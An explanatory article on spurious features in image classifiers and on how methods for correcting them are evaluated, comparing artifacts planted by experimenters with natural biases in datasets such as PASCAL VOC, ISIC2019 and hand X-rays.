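# Evaluating bias-correction methods: planted artifacts, natural biases and realistic tests

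## Spurious features, corrected models and the usual test

In machine learning, a spurious feature, also called a confounder or a shortcut, is a property of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. If most photographs of harmless moles in a training set show a band-aid, a classifier trained on them may come to treat the band-aid as evidence that a mole is harmless. An artifact is a spurious feature that comes from the way people made the data, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a lesion or the colour tint of one scanner. Bias correction means changing a trained model so that it stops relying on a spurious feature while keeping what it has learned about the task. Researchers have proposed many correction methods, and much of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which the researchers inserted the artifact themselves.

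### How training produces the reliance

Ordinary training searches for the model f with the lowest average error over the training samples. For n samples x_i with labels y_i, it minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. This formula does not distinguish valid features from spurious ones. If a watermark predicts the label for 98 samples in 100, a model that relies on it is penalised only on the other two. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two further reasons why networks rely on spurious features. Neural networks tend to learn features that are easy to fit, and a watermark is often easier to fit than the shape of an animal. A large network can also memorise the few samples that contradict the shortcut, so its training error can fall to zero while it still fails on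 new samples of that kind.

Researchers usually collect one dataset and split it into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. Any feature that correlates with the label in the training set therefore also correlates with it in the other two. A test set from a different source would expose the problem.

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object categories. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear model. Both were scored on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that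 do not. They nearly tied on horses, at 81.60 per cent for the neural network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. The older design did much worse on other animals, scoring 49.58 per cent against 74.04 for sheep and 47.60 against 61.10 for cows.

Horses were probably easier for the Fisher vector classifier because about a fifth of the horse images carried a copyright tag along the bottom edge. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. Many of the remaining horse photographs came from riding tournaments, and there the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The benchmark's training and test images came from the same automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, so a classifier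 that had learned the tag also scored better on the test images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the challenge noticed the tags for many years.

Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expression. The horse failed when it could not see the questioner's face.

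A medical case shows the same mechanism with a spurious feature that is much harder to pinpoint. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent in the NIH data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without, and 0.5 is chance. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

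The pooled score was also higher than the score on either hospital alone (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at the NIH). Differences between the hospitals can explain this, since ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-ray, already yields an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each.

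A network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model did so, but a further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, 5 per cent of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the hospitals used for training and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is far too wide for that imprecision to explain.

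### Groups, and two ways to average over them

Measuring this kind of failure requires evaluating groups of samples separately instead of averaging over all samples alike. The groups are usually defined as in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), where each group contains all samples that share both a class and a value of the spurious feature. A minority group is rare because its samples break the usual link between the two. The same paper introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear over water in this dataset, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

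Average group accuracy (AGA) is the mean of the accuracies reached in each group, whatever the group's size. Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of them. Take a made-up set of skin photographs in which rulers mostly appear beside malignant lesions, and a model that answers "malignant" whenever it detects a ruler and "benign" otherwise:

| Group | Share of data | Model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
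| Benign, no ruler | 49% | benign | 100% |
| Benign, ruler | 1% | malignant | 0% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 1% | benign | 0% |
| Malignant, ruler | 49% | malignant | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 0.49 + 0.49, or 98 per cent. AGA is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4, or 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. WGA is 0. A second model that ignores rulers and classifies nine in ten lesions correctly in every group would score 90 per cent on all three measures. Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick the ruler detector. These proportions are realistic for this literature, as Delzer and Bender used the same 49/1/1/49 split in several of their experiments.

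*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that WGA indicates how a method would perform if the data it encountered in use were heavily skewed towards the hardest group. Delzer and Bender prefer AGA as the main measure because it makes no assumption about which group matters most. AGA does weight all groups equally, which is also an assumption, though a reasonable one when nobody knows how common each group will be in use.

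### Attribution maps and activations

AGA and WGA can be computed only after someone has found the spurious feature and labelled the test samples for it. In the horse case, an explanation of the model revealed the feature, and many correction methods also start from explanations.

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels and the map is a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output value and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed in a ratio of 3 to 1, they receive 6 and 2. This continues down to the pixels and keeps the total constant, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. For the Fisher vector classifier, much of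 the score in the tagged horse pictures was on the corner with the tag.

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called activations. Splitting the network after any layer gives f(x) = h(a(x)), where a(x) is the list of activations at that layer and h is the remaining layers. If the list has 512 entries, every image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Images with a given artifact often lie to one side of images without it, and the direction from one cluster to the other, called a concept activation vector, can then represent the artifact. This helps with artifacts that have no specific region for a heatmap to highlight. Brightening a photograph, for example, changes all of its pixels, but may still move the activations in a consistent direction.

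### The usual test

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, give a clear example of the standard experiment. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to 20 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images in eight classes, and to no other images. In three other medical datasets, they added a timestamp, extra brightness or a burst of constant signal, each to 10 to 50 per cent of one class only.

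They then trained a model on the altered data and checked that it had learned to use the artifact, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. They tested it on a clean version of the test set, without the planted artifact, and a poisoned version, with the artifact inserted into samples of every class so that it carries no information about the label. VGG16, a widely used image network, classified 85 per cent of the clean skin images correctly and 25 per cent of the poisoned ones. The share of non-melanoma lesions that it mistook for melanoma rose from 4 to 88 per cent.

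Some experimenters deliberately try to produce the gap. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) planted a timestamp in half of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a fish. To make their models more sensitive to the timestamp, they also stamped 0.1 per cent of images from all classes and relabelled those as tench. They adjusted the share of affected samples for each network, because some networks picked up a given artifact less readily than others.

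The researchers then correct the model, often by training it a little further with an added penalty on use of the artifact, and compare clean and poisoned accuracy again. For a fair baseline, they give another copy of the model the same further training without the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues tested a correction on hand X-rays after brightening the images of one age class. The baseline VGG-16 scored 78.8 per cent on clean images and 49.8 per cent on poisoned ones. The correction raised poisoned accuracy to 77.7 per cent and left clean accuracy unchanged. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, and an artifact hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, poisoned accuracy rose from 62.9 to 75.6 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 84.2 to 78.7 per cent. Such a loss, which poisoned accuracy alone would not have revealed, is collateral damage, meaning that the correction has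 suppressed valid features along with the spurious one.

The clean set holds the groups without the artifact, and the poisoned set holds the groups with it. In this design at least one group is normally empty during training, since no image outside the chosen class carries the artifact. The clean set can still contain other artifacts. ISIC2019, for example, has rulers, band-aids and skin markings as well as the planted black circle, so a model can pass the test on both sets and still rely on rulers.

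### Planted and natural, localised and diffuse

The black circle is a planted artifact. The experimenters know where it is, how often it occurs and which class it goes with, and they can produce the same image with and without it. The copyright tag is a natural artifact, meaning it was already in the images when the dataset's makers collected them. Artifacts can also be classed as localised, if a mask can outline them, or diffuse, if they extend over most or all of the input.

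| | Localised | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | timestamp, black circle | added brightness, altered least significant bits |
| Natural | copyright tag, band-aid, ruler | tint of one laboratory's images, traces of a hospital's equipment |

Some natural spurious features are properties of the object itself rather than artifacts. In a set of ovarian follicle images that Delzer and Bender used, larger follicles tend to be more mature, but size is not a valid criterion of maturity. Size also varies continuously, unlike a timestamp, which is either present or absent.

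A poisoned test set is harder to build for natural artifacts, because there is usually no version of each image with the artifact added. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) cropped band-aids out of real skin photographs and pasted them onto others, but warned that a pasted band-aid may cover part of the lesion that the model needs. For portraits in which shirt collars were associated with dark hair, Dreyer and colleagues instead used only test photographs that already contained a collar. This keeps the images real, but the mix of hair colours then depends on the collection.

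Success with a planted artifact may not carry over to a dataset whose biases nobody planted. The copyright tag resembles a planted artifact in most respects, since it is small, visible, and either present or absent, but the hospital signal in the X-rays does not. Some of that signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, which a mask could outline. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Their networks could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and the researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

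## How the correction methods work and what information each needs

A correction method needs some description of the artifact it should remove. For the copyright tag on the horse pictures, an outline of the tag is enough. The hospital traces in the chest X-rays have no outline, so a method for them needs other information, such as a list of affected images or an expert's judgement of altered images. Each kind of description relies on assumptions about the artifact, so a method that works well on one artifact can fail on another that doesn't fit those assumptions.

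### Penalising the model inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a method now known as RRR. It uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. For each image n, an annotator draws a mask A, setting A_nd = 1 where pixel d should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

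Here ŷ_nk is the probability the model assigns to class k for image n, y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the θ_i are the model's weights. The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a common way to keep the weights small. The middle term squares the gradient at every marked pixel, so any sensitivity inside the mask raises the loss. In most experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

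They considered rewarding large gradients at the relevant pixels instead, but a model often has small gradients everywhere when its prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients at the relevant pixels should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because a human's mask may be imprecise.

Ross and colleagues ran one test on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images the shade of the square encoded the digit, and in the test images it was random. An uncorrected network classified 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly but only 55 per cent of the test images, compared with 96 per cent on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares overcame the problem. In a simpler dataset of 5-by-5-pixel images, where either of two rules gave the right answer, they needed about 1,000 masks,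 or 5 per cent of the data, to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included masked examples.

RRR assumes that the artifact occupies its own region of the image. A colour tint covers the whole image, so its mask is 1 everywhere, and the penalty discourages sensitivity to the lesion as much as to the tint. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RRR to the brightened hand X-rays, VGG-16's accuracy on images with the artifact did not change.

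Even with a good mask, a small gradient is only limited evidence that the model ignores the artifact, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and removing a whole watermark is a large one. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) also note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that other researchers have altered models to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions. Penalizing a model's explanations therefore does not guarantee that it has stopped using the artifact.

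Ross and colleagues also describe a version for cases where nobody knows what to mask. They train a model, mask the pixels where its gradients are largest, train a second model with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. This produces a set of models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them.

### Finding the artifact's direction

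Methods that work on activations use a concept activation vector (CAV) instead of a mask. Computing a CAV requires images with and without the artifact. Each image i has an artifact label t_i, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not, and a list of activations a_i at the chosen layer.

The usual approach is to train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations and to use its weights as the direction v. With ridge regression, one of several options, this means minimising

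Σ_i (t_i − vᵀa_i − b)² + λ‖v‖²

where b is a constant and λ limits the size of the weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the prediction and look for the direction that best explains the activations, given the label. They minimise Σ_i ‖a_i − v t_i − b‖², where b is now a constant vector. The solution, which they call a pattern CAV, is

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

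This is the covariance of each activation with the artifact label, divided by the variance of the label. For a 0/1 label, it equals the mean activation of images with the artifact minus the mean activation of images without it.

The two directions can differ because a classifier's weights also depend on signals unrelated to the artifact. In a made-up layer with two units, a ruler raises unit 1 by 1 on average and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Skin tone, which is unrelated to rulers here, moves both units up or down together. Each unit has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The difference of means is still (1, 0), since skin tone averages out. The best linear classifier points along (1, −0.5), because subtracting half of unit 2 cancels part of the variation due to skin tone. This lowers the variance of the classifier's score from 1 to 0.75, while the gap between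 the average scores of images with and without a ruler stays at 1. The classifier is therefore better at detecting rulers, but its direction is about 27 degrees from the true one. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines, the most common choice for CAVs, both tend towards such tilted directions.

Scale causes a further error. If one unit's activations become 1,000 times larger, its logistic regression weight must be 1,000 times smaller to give the same score, whereas its difference of means grows by the same factor as the activations. Rescaling all units before training the classifier reduces this error, but researchers often skip that step.

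Researchers who plant an artifact can find its true direction by running the same image through the model with and without the artifact and subtracting the activations. They can then compare a CAV with that direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For three planted artifacts in VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found that similarity to the average change in activations was above 0.9 for the pattern CAV and below 0.6 for the CAVs from every classifier they tried.

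Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, used a stricter measure that compares the CAV with the change in each image separately. They examined a green box planted in FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, and light reflections, which occur naturally in ISIC2019. These are their results for the network ResNet-18:

| Artifact | Images used to compute the CAV | Pattern CAV | Classifier CAV |
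|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (planted) | taken from the dataset | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Green box (planted) | the same images with and without it | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Reflection (natural) | taken from the dataset | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Reflection (natural) | the same images with and without it | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The pattern CAV was better in every row, and matched pairs of images improved it further. Planting an artifact produces such pairs automatically. For reflections, Bareeva and colleagues had to paste them onto clean photographs, and it would be hard to do the same with the traces of a scanner. An evaluation that computes its CAVs from matched pairs therefore gives the method a better direction than it would have in most real uses.

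Delzer and Bender advise taking all the images from one class. If most images with rulers show malignant lesions and most without show benign ones, the difference between the two sets is partly the difference between malignant and benign lesions, and removing it removes valid features. The choice of layer also matters, because early layers tend to represent colours and edges, while later ones tend to represent objects such as band-aids. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout, and say that how to choose the best layer remains an open question.

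### Removing, adding or penalising the direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can use it in several ways. Anders and colleagues introduced a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which later authors extended.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts an extra step after the chosen layer. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces the activations a by

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

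where the reference point z is the mean activation of images without the artifact. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the image lies from the reference point along the artifact direction, and the formula subtracts that distance. If v = (1, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.5), an image at (3, 1) moves to (0.2, 1). All images end up with the same value along v, so the rest of the network can no longer tell which of them carried the artifact. The method requires no retraining, although some users fine-tune the later layers afterwards. The earlier layers must then stay fixed, since the artifact's direction could otherwise move away from v.

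This projection is harmless only if the directions of all valid features are orthogonal to v, that is, at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues themselves call this a strong assumption. If a valid feature has a cosine similarity of c with the artifact direction, the projection leaves a fraction 1 − c² of its strength along its original direction. The loss is 1 per cent at a similarity of 0.1 and 36 per cent at 0.6.

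The assumption requires all clean images to have roughly the same value along v, but Bareeva and colleagues found that they did not in ResNet-18. The green box was paired with the label of one bird class, and clean birds of that class also scored high on the green-box direction. In the skin photographs, pale skin and white patches scored high on the reflection direction. The projection therefore alters images that never had the artifact, and later measurements confirm that this collateral damage can be large.

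The formula also treats one value of the feature as "absent", which works for a ruler because an image can lack one. But when tissue images from two hospitals have different tints, neither tint means the feature is absent. Delzer and Bender had to choose one arbitrarily as the reference, and they treated that choice as another setting to tune.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact instead of removing it. The formula is the same, but z is now the mean activation of images with the artifact. An uncorrected model would assign most of the changed images to the artifact's class, so A-ClArC must also retrain the layers after the insertion. During retraining, the artifact appears alongside every class, so it no longer helps the model predict the class. Anders and colleagues preferred adding the artifact partly because removing it from the image itself can be impossible, for example when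 an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels beneath it.

The original A-ClArC algorithm adds the artifact to each sample with a probability that the user sets, although later papers describe it as changing every sample. Unless the probability is 1, some of the spurious correlation remains. For example, if 20 per cent of one class already carry the artifact and the probability is 0.5, 60 per cent of that class carry it during retraining, compared with 50 per cent of samples in the other classes.

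Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and changes how the rest of the network responds to them. It applies the idea of RRR to activations, adding to the training loss the term

λ (∇_a [m · h(a)] · v)²

where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the activations, and m is a list with one weight per class. The term is large when a small step along v would change the output. As with P-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one stay fixed during training.

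The list m can limit the correction to one class. For the timestamp that Dreyer and colleagues planted in photographs of tench, they could penalise the tench output and leave "digital clock" free to rely on similar features. P-ClArC and A-ClArC cannot limit the correction in this way. To correct all classes at once, drawing each entry of m at random from −1 and 1 for every sample works better than setting them all to 1. This is probably because an artifact that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount does not change their sum, so the penalty would miss it if every entry were 1.

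An inaccurate direction weakens this method, and the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the output in the two-unit example is 2a₁ + 3a₂, so that a ruler, which raises unit 1, adds 2 to it. With the true direction (1, 0), m = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty is 2² = 4. With the classifier's direction (1, −0.5), it is only (2 − 1.5)² = 0.25. If the output were 1.5a₁ + 3a₂, the penalty with the classifier's direction would be zero, although a ruler would still add 1.5 to the output. A check that used the same wrong direction would find no remaining sensitivity to the ruler.

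RR-ClArC increased training time for VGG-16 by about 20 per cent, while RRR increased it by about 73 per cent because it has to trace gradients all the way back to the pixels.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues developed reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) to limit the damage that P-ClArC does to clean images. In their example, a model relies on striped hurdles to detect horses. Suppressing the hurdle direction can also suppress stripes, which the model needs to recognise zebras. R-ClArC first runs the image through the network without correction. A rule r(x) then selects which artifacts, if any, to suppress for that image. The second part of the network runs again, on projected activations, only if the rule selects an artifact.

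The rule can depend on the predicted class, so that the hurdle correction applies only when the model predicts "horse". It can also depend on a detector that checks whether the artifact is present, or on both the class and the detector. Alternatively, it can depend on whether an attribution map gives the artifact a high score, or an expert can decide. A classifier CAV is probably the better choice for the detector, since Pahde and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to separate images rather than model the direction itself.

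When the rule selects several artifacts, R-ClArC removes them jointly:

a′ = a − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ (a − z)

The columns of V are the selected CAVs, and z is the mean activation of images that have none of these artifacts. The matrix in the middle corrects for overlap between the CAVs, so the formula does not subtract a shared component twice. Correcting for each additional artifact removes another direction from the activations and leaves fewer images for computing z.

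R-ClArC depends on the rule that decides which images get the projection. If the detector misses an artifact, the model stays uncorrected for that image. A rule based on the predicted class doesn't protect clean images of that class when they lie along the artifact direction, as in the green-box experiment. Any image that gets the projection loses the same valid features as it would under P-ClArC.

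### Letting a teacher relabel altered images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs neither masks nor artifact labels. It works with counterfactual images, which are versions of real images with a small, realistic change that flips the model's answer. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure in these steps:

1. Train a generative model on the available images. They used a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step.
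2. For each image, use the generative model to search for a small change that flips the biased model's prediction.
3. Show the changed image to a teacher, either a human expert or a model without the bias, who decides which class it now belongs to.
4. If the teacher finds that the true class has not changed, add the image to the training data with its original label. Discard the others.
5. Train the biased model further on the enlarged dataset.

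For the ruler detector from the made-up skin photographs, the easiest way to flip the answer on a malignant lesion with a ruler is to erase the ruler. A dermatologist acting as the teacher would still call the lesion malignant, so the dataset gains a malignant lesion without a ruler, which belongs to a minority group. If the change had made the lesion itself look benign, the teacher's label would have matched the model's, and the image would have added no new information about rulers. The share of changed images on which the two labels match, called feedback accuracy, indicates how far the correction has progressed.

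The teacher judges only the class and does not need to know in advance what the artifact is. CFKD can also add examples to a group that had none in the training data, and in principle it can correct several artifacts at once.

These advantages depend on the quality of the generated images. The search can end in an adversarial example, a nearly invisible change to the image that flips the model's prediction without revealing any feature. The search method that Delzer and Bender used counters this by using a smoothed copy of the biased model to guide the search, pushing each image towards a single change, and blocking changes it has already tried. The generative model also learns from the same biased data, so it must produce combinations of features that it has rarely seen.

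Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 training and validation images, so a human expert acting as the teacher would have to judge up to 4,000 counterfactuals. Their teacher was a second model, trained on data in which all groups were equally large. This makes the experiment repeatable, but a practitioner with a biased dataset lacks such data, so the result would hold in practice only if a human expert judged the images about as accurately as the model.

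### Two baselines that use no explanations

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that ordinary training has taught the network the valid features and that the only fault is in the last layer, which gives the spurious feature too much weight. The user assembles a set with the same number of samples from each group and retrains only the last layer on it. DFR cannot give more weight to a valid feature that the earlier layers never learned.

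The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. With eight samples in the smallest of four groups, as in most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, DFR has 32 samples to learn from. More classes and artifacts divide the data further. ISIC2019 has eight classes, so counting only rulers, band-aids and skin markings, each present or absent, gives 8 × 2³ = 64 groups. The developers of DFR recommend using samples that the network has not already trained on. Delzer and Bender used training samples anyway, because holding data back would have weakened the shared starting model for every other method. They note that reusing training samples probably made DFR look worse.

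Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) changes the training objective. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Training on the worst group alone would be unstable, so in practice each step uses all groups and multiplies each group's loss by a weight, which is larger for groups with higher losses so far.

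Group DRO stops giving minority samples extra weight once their training loss is close to zero, so a large network can make the method ineffective by memorising them. Users therefore need strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of samples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, a group of 8 samples gets an extra 0.35 and a group of 392 gets 0.05, so small groups get more weight even when the network fits them well.

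The two baselines, DFR and Group DRO, need the artifact's values to form groups, but the artifact doesn't need to have a shape or a direction. Grouping is easy for a timestamp, but for a continuous feature such as the size of an ovarian follicle, someone has to choose a cut-off. Every group must also contain samples. The usual planted experiment leaves a group empty, so neither method can run on it. Including them requires planting the artifact in some images of every class.

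### What each method requires

Planting an artifact provides most of this information without manual annotation. The program that inserts a timestamp can save an exact mask and an error-free label for each image, and it can produce as many images of any group as needed. With a natural artifact, people or automatic tools have to supply the same information, and their errors affect the correction. For example, Dreyer and colleagues derived the RRR masks for shirt collars in portraits from a CAV, so a poor CAV would have produced poor masks.

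| Method | What the user must supply | Artifacts that meet its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | masks for a sample of images; training data | localised ones, such as a watermark; not a colour tint |
| P-ClArC | artifact labels for some images, with and without the artifact, in one class | localised or diffuse, if the direction is nearly orthogonal to valid features and no class needs the feature |
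| A-ClArC | the same labels; training data | as for P-ClArC |
| RR-ClArC | the same labels; training data | localised or diffuse, if the CAV is accurate; other classes may need the feature |
| R-ClArC | the same labels for each artifact; a list of affected classes or an artifact detector | those that a detector finds reliably or that affect only a few classes |
| CFKD | a generative model; a teacher; training data | those that the generative model can change without changing the class |
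| DFR | group labels for a balanced set, preferably held out | any with distinct values, if the network has learned the valid features and no group is tiny |
| Group DRO | group labels for all training and validation samples | any with distinct values, if each group is too large to memorise |

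## Planted and natural artifacts compared

A typical planted artifact, such as a timestamp, differs from most natural ones in five ways. It is localised, it is either present or absent, it occurs in only one class, it is the only bias under test, and the experimenters know everything about it. Each of these properties makes correction easier.

When an artifact is localised, RRR can penalise it through a mask without affecting the rest of the image, but natural artifacts often cover something the model needs. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) note that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion in skin photographs. The overlap can also arise inside the network. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues give the example of skin tone, which a network may represent together with the colour patterns of a lesion.

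An artifact that is either present or absent is easy to label and gives P-ClArC a clear "absent" value to restore, unlike a feature that varies by degree, such as the size of an ovarian follicle.

If only one class carries the artifact, a method can limit its correction to that class. Rulers and dark corners, however, appear in images of both benign and malignant lesions, at different frequencies.

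A model that loses its only strong shortcut has to rely on valid features, but with natural data it may switch to another shortcut. *VB-Mitigator* (2025) presents a software framework for comparing correction methods. According to the paper, early studies mostly dealt with a single bias, often in synthetic data, and many existing methods struggle on newer datasets with several biases.

Because experimenters know everything about a planted artifact, they can avoid errors in masks and labels and adjust the experiment until the model relies on the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues hid a message in skin photographs by overwriting three bits of each pixel value for two of their networks and two bits for the third. They also trained their three ImageNet models for 13, 8 and 5 passes through the data, because the networks reacted to the planted timestamp at different speeds.

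### Two markers in the same X-rays

Running the same corrections on a natural and a planted artifact in one dataset is the most direct way to find out how much these properties matter. *Reveal to Revise*, by Pahde and colleagues, did this with 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which networks had to sort into five age groups. The natural artifact was the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand to show which side of the body it is from. All hands appear at a similar size in the images, so the marker looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and a network can estimate age from it. The marker is localised, but its size matters as well as its presence. The planted artifact was the text "Clever Hans", added to half the images of the youngest group.

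To make the poisoned test sets, they pasted real "L" markers from other X-rays onto the images, or inserted the text. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives F1 in per cent for VGG-16. CDEP is related to RRR and also needs masks, but it measures the importance of the masked pixels without gradients.

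| Correction | Poisoned, natural "L" | Poisoned, planted text | Original, natural "L" | Original, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 16.2 | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| RRR | 66.1 | 44.6 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| CDEP | 62.8 | 26.9 | 76.3 | 82.7 |
| P-ClArC | 62.2 | 23.5 | 76.7 | 57.2 |
| A-ClArC | 63.2 | 55.1 | 76.1 | 84.3 |

The planted text lowered the uncorrected model's F1 by 66.1 points and the natural marker, the "L", lowered it by 15.2, so a correction could regain far more on the planted text. RRR gained 28.4 points on the planted text and 4.7 on the natural marker, while A-ClArC gained 38.9 and 1.8. The share of the lost F1 that a correction recovers is a fairer measure. RRR recovered 43 per cent on the planted text and 31 per cent on the natural marker, calculated as (66.1 − 61.4) / (76.6 − 61.4). A-ClArC recovered 59 and 12 per cent. The planted artifact still makes both methods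 look better, but for RRR the difference is modest.

It also matters which network and dataset the experimenters choose. Pahde and colleagues ran the same comparison on the skin lesions of ISIC2019, with band-aids as the natural artifact and the text in 10 per cent of the melanoma images. These are the shares of lost F1 recovered in both datasets, calculated from their results:

| Data | Network | RRR, natural | RRR, planted | A-ClArC, natural | A-ClArC, planted |
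|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | VGG-16 | 31% | 43% | 12% | 59% |
| Hands | ResNet-18 | 27% | 26% | 64% | 51% |
| Hands | EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 28% | 18% | 37% |
| Skin | VGG-16 | 32% | 44% | 19% | 7% |
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 20% | 73% | 17% | 32% |
| Skin | EfficientNet-B0 | 19% | 59% | 5% | 73% |

With CDEP and P-ClArC included, there are 22 combinations of dataset, network and method. The planted artifact produced the larger gain in points in 18 of them, but the larger recovered share in only 12. Reporting gains in points therefore overstates the advantage of planted artifacts.

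A method can even look worse on planted artifacts than on natural ones. On the skin images, P-ClArC recovered between 9 and 15 per cent of the F1 lost to band-aids, but none of the F1 lost to planted text with any of the three networks. On the hand X-rays, removing the planted text with P-ClArC cut VGG-16's F1 on the original images from 82.3 to 57.2, while removing the "L" caused no such drop. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text was too strong a signal for VGG-16 on the skin images. They had retrained only the last layers of the network, which was not enough for it to learn another way of recognising melanoma.

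Two weaknesses in the comparison mostly affect the natural artifacts. First, pasted artifacts can hide valid features, and no correction can recover that part of the loss. If hidden anatomy accounted for 5 of the 15.2 points lost to the "L", RRR would have recovered 46 per cent of the rest, slightly more than the share it recovered for the planted text. A-ClArC would still have recovered only 18 per cent. Second, the losses are small. ResNet-18 lost 7.0 points to the "L", so a one-point change shifts the recovered share by 14 percentage points. With about 1,260 test images, a one-point change could be due to chance.

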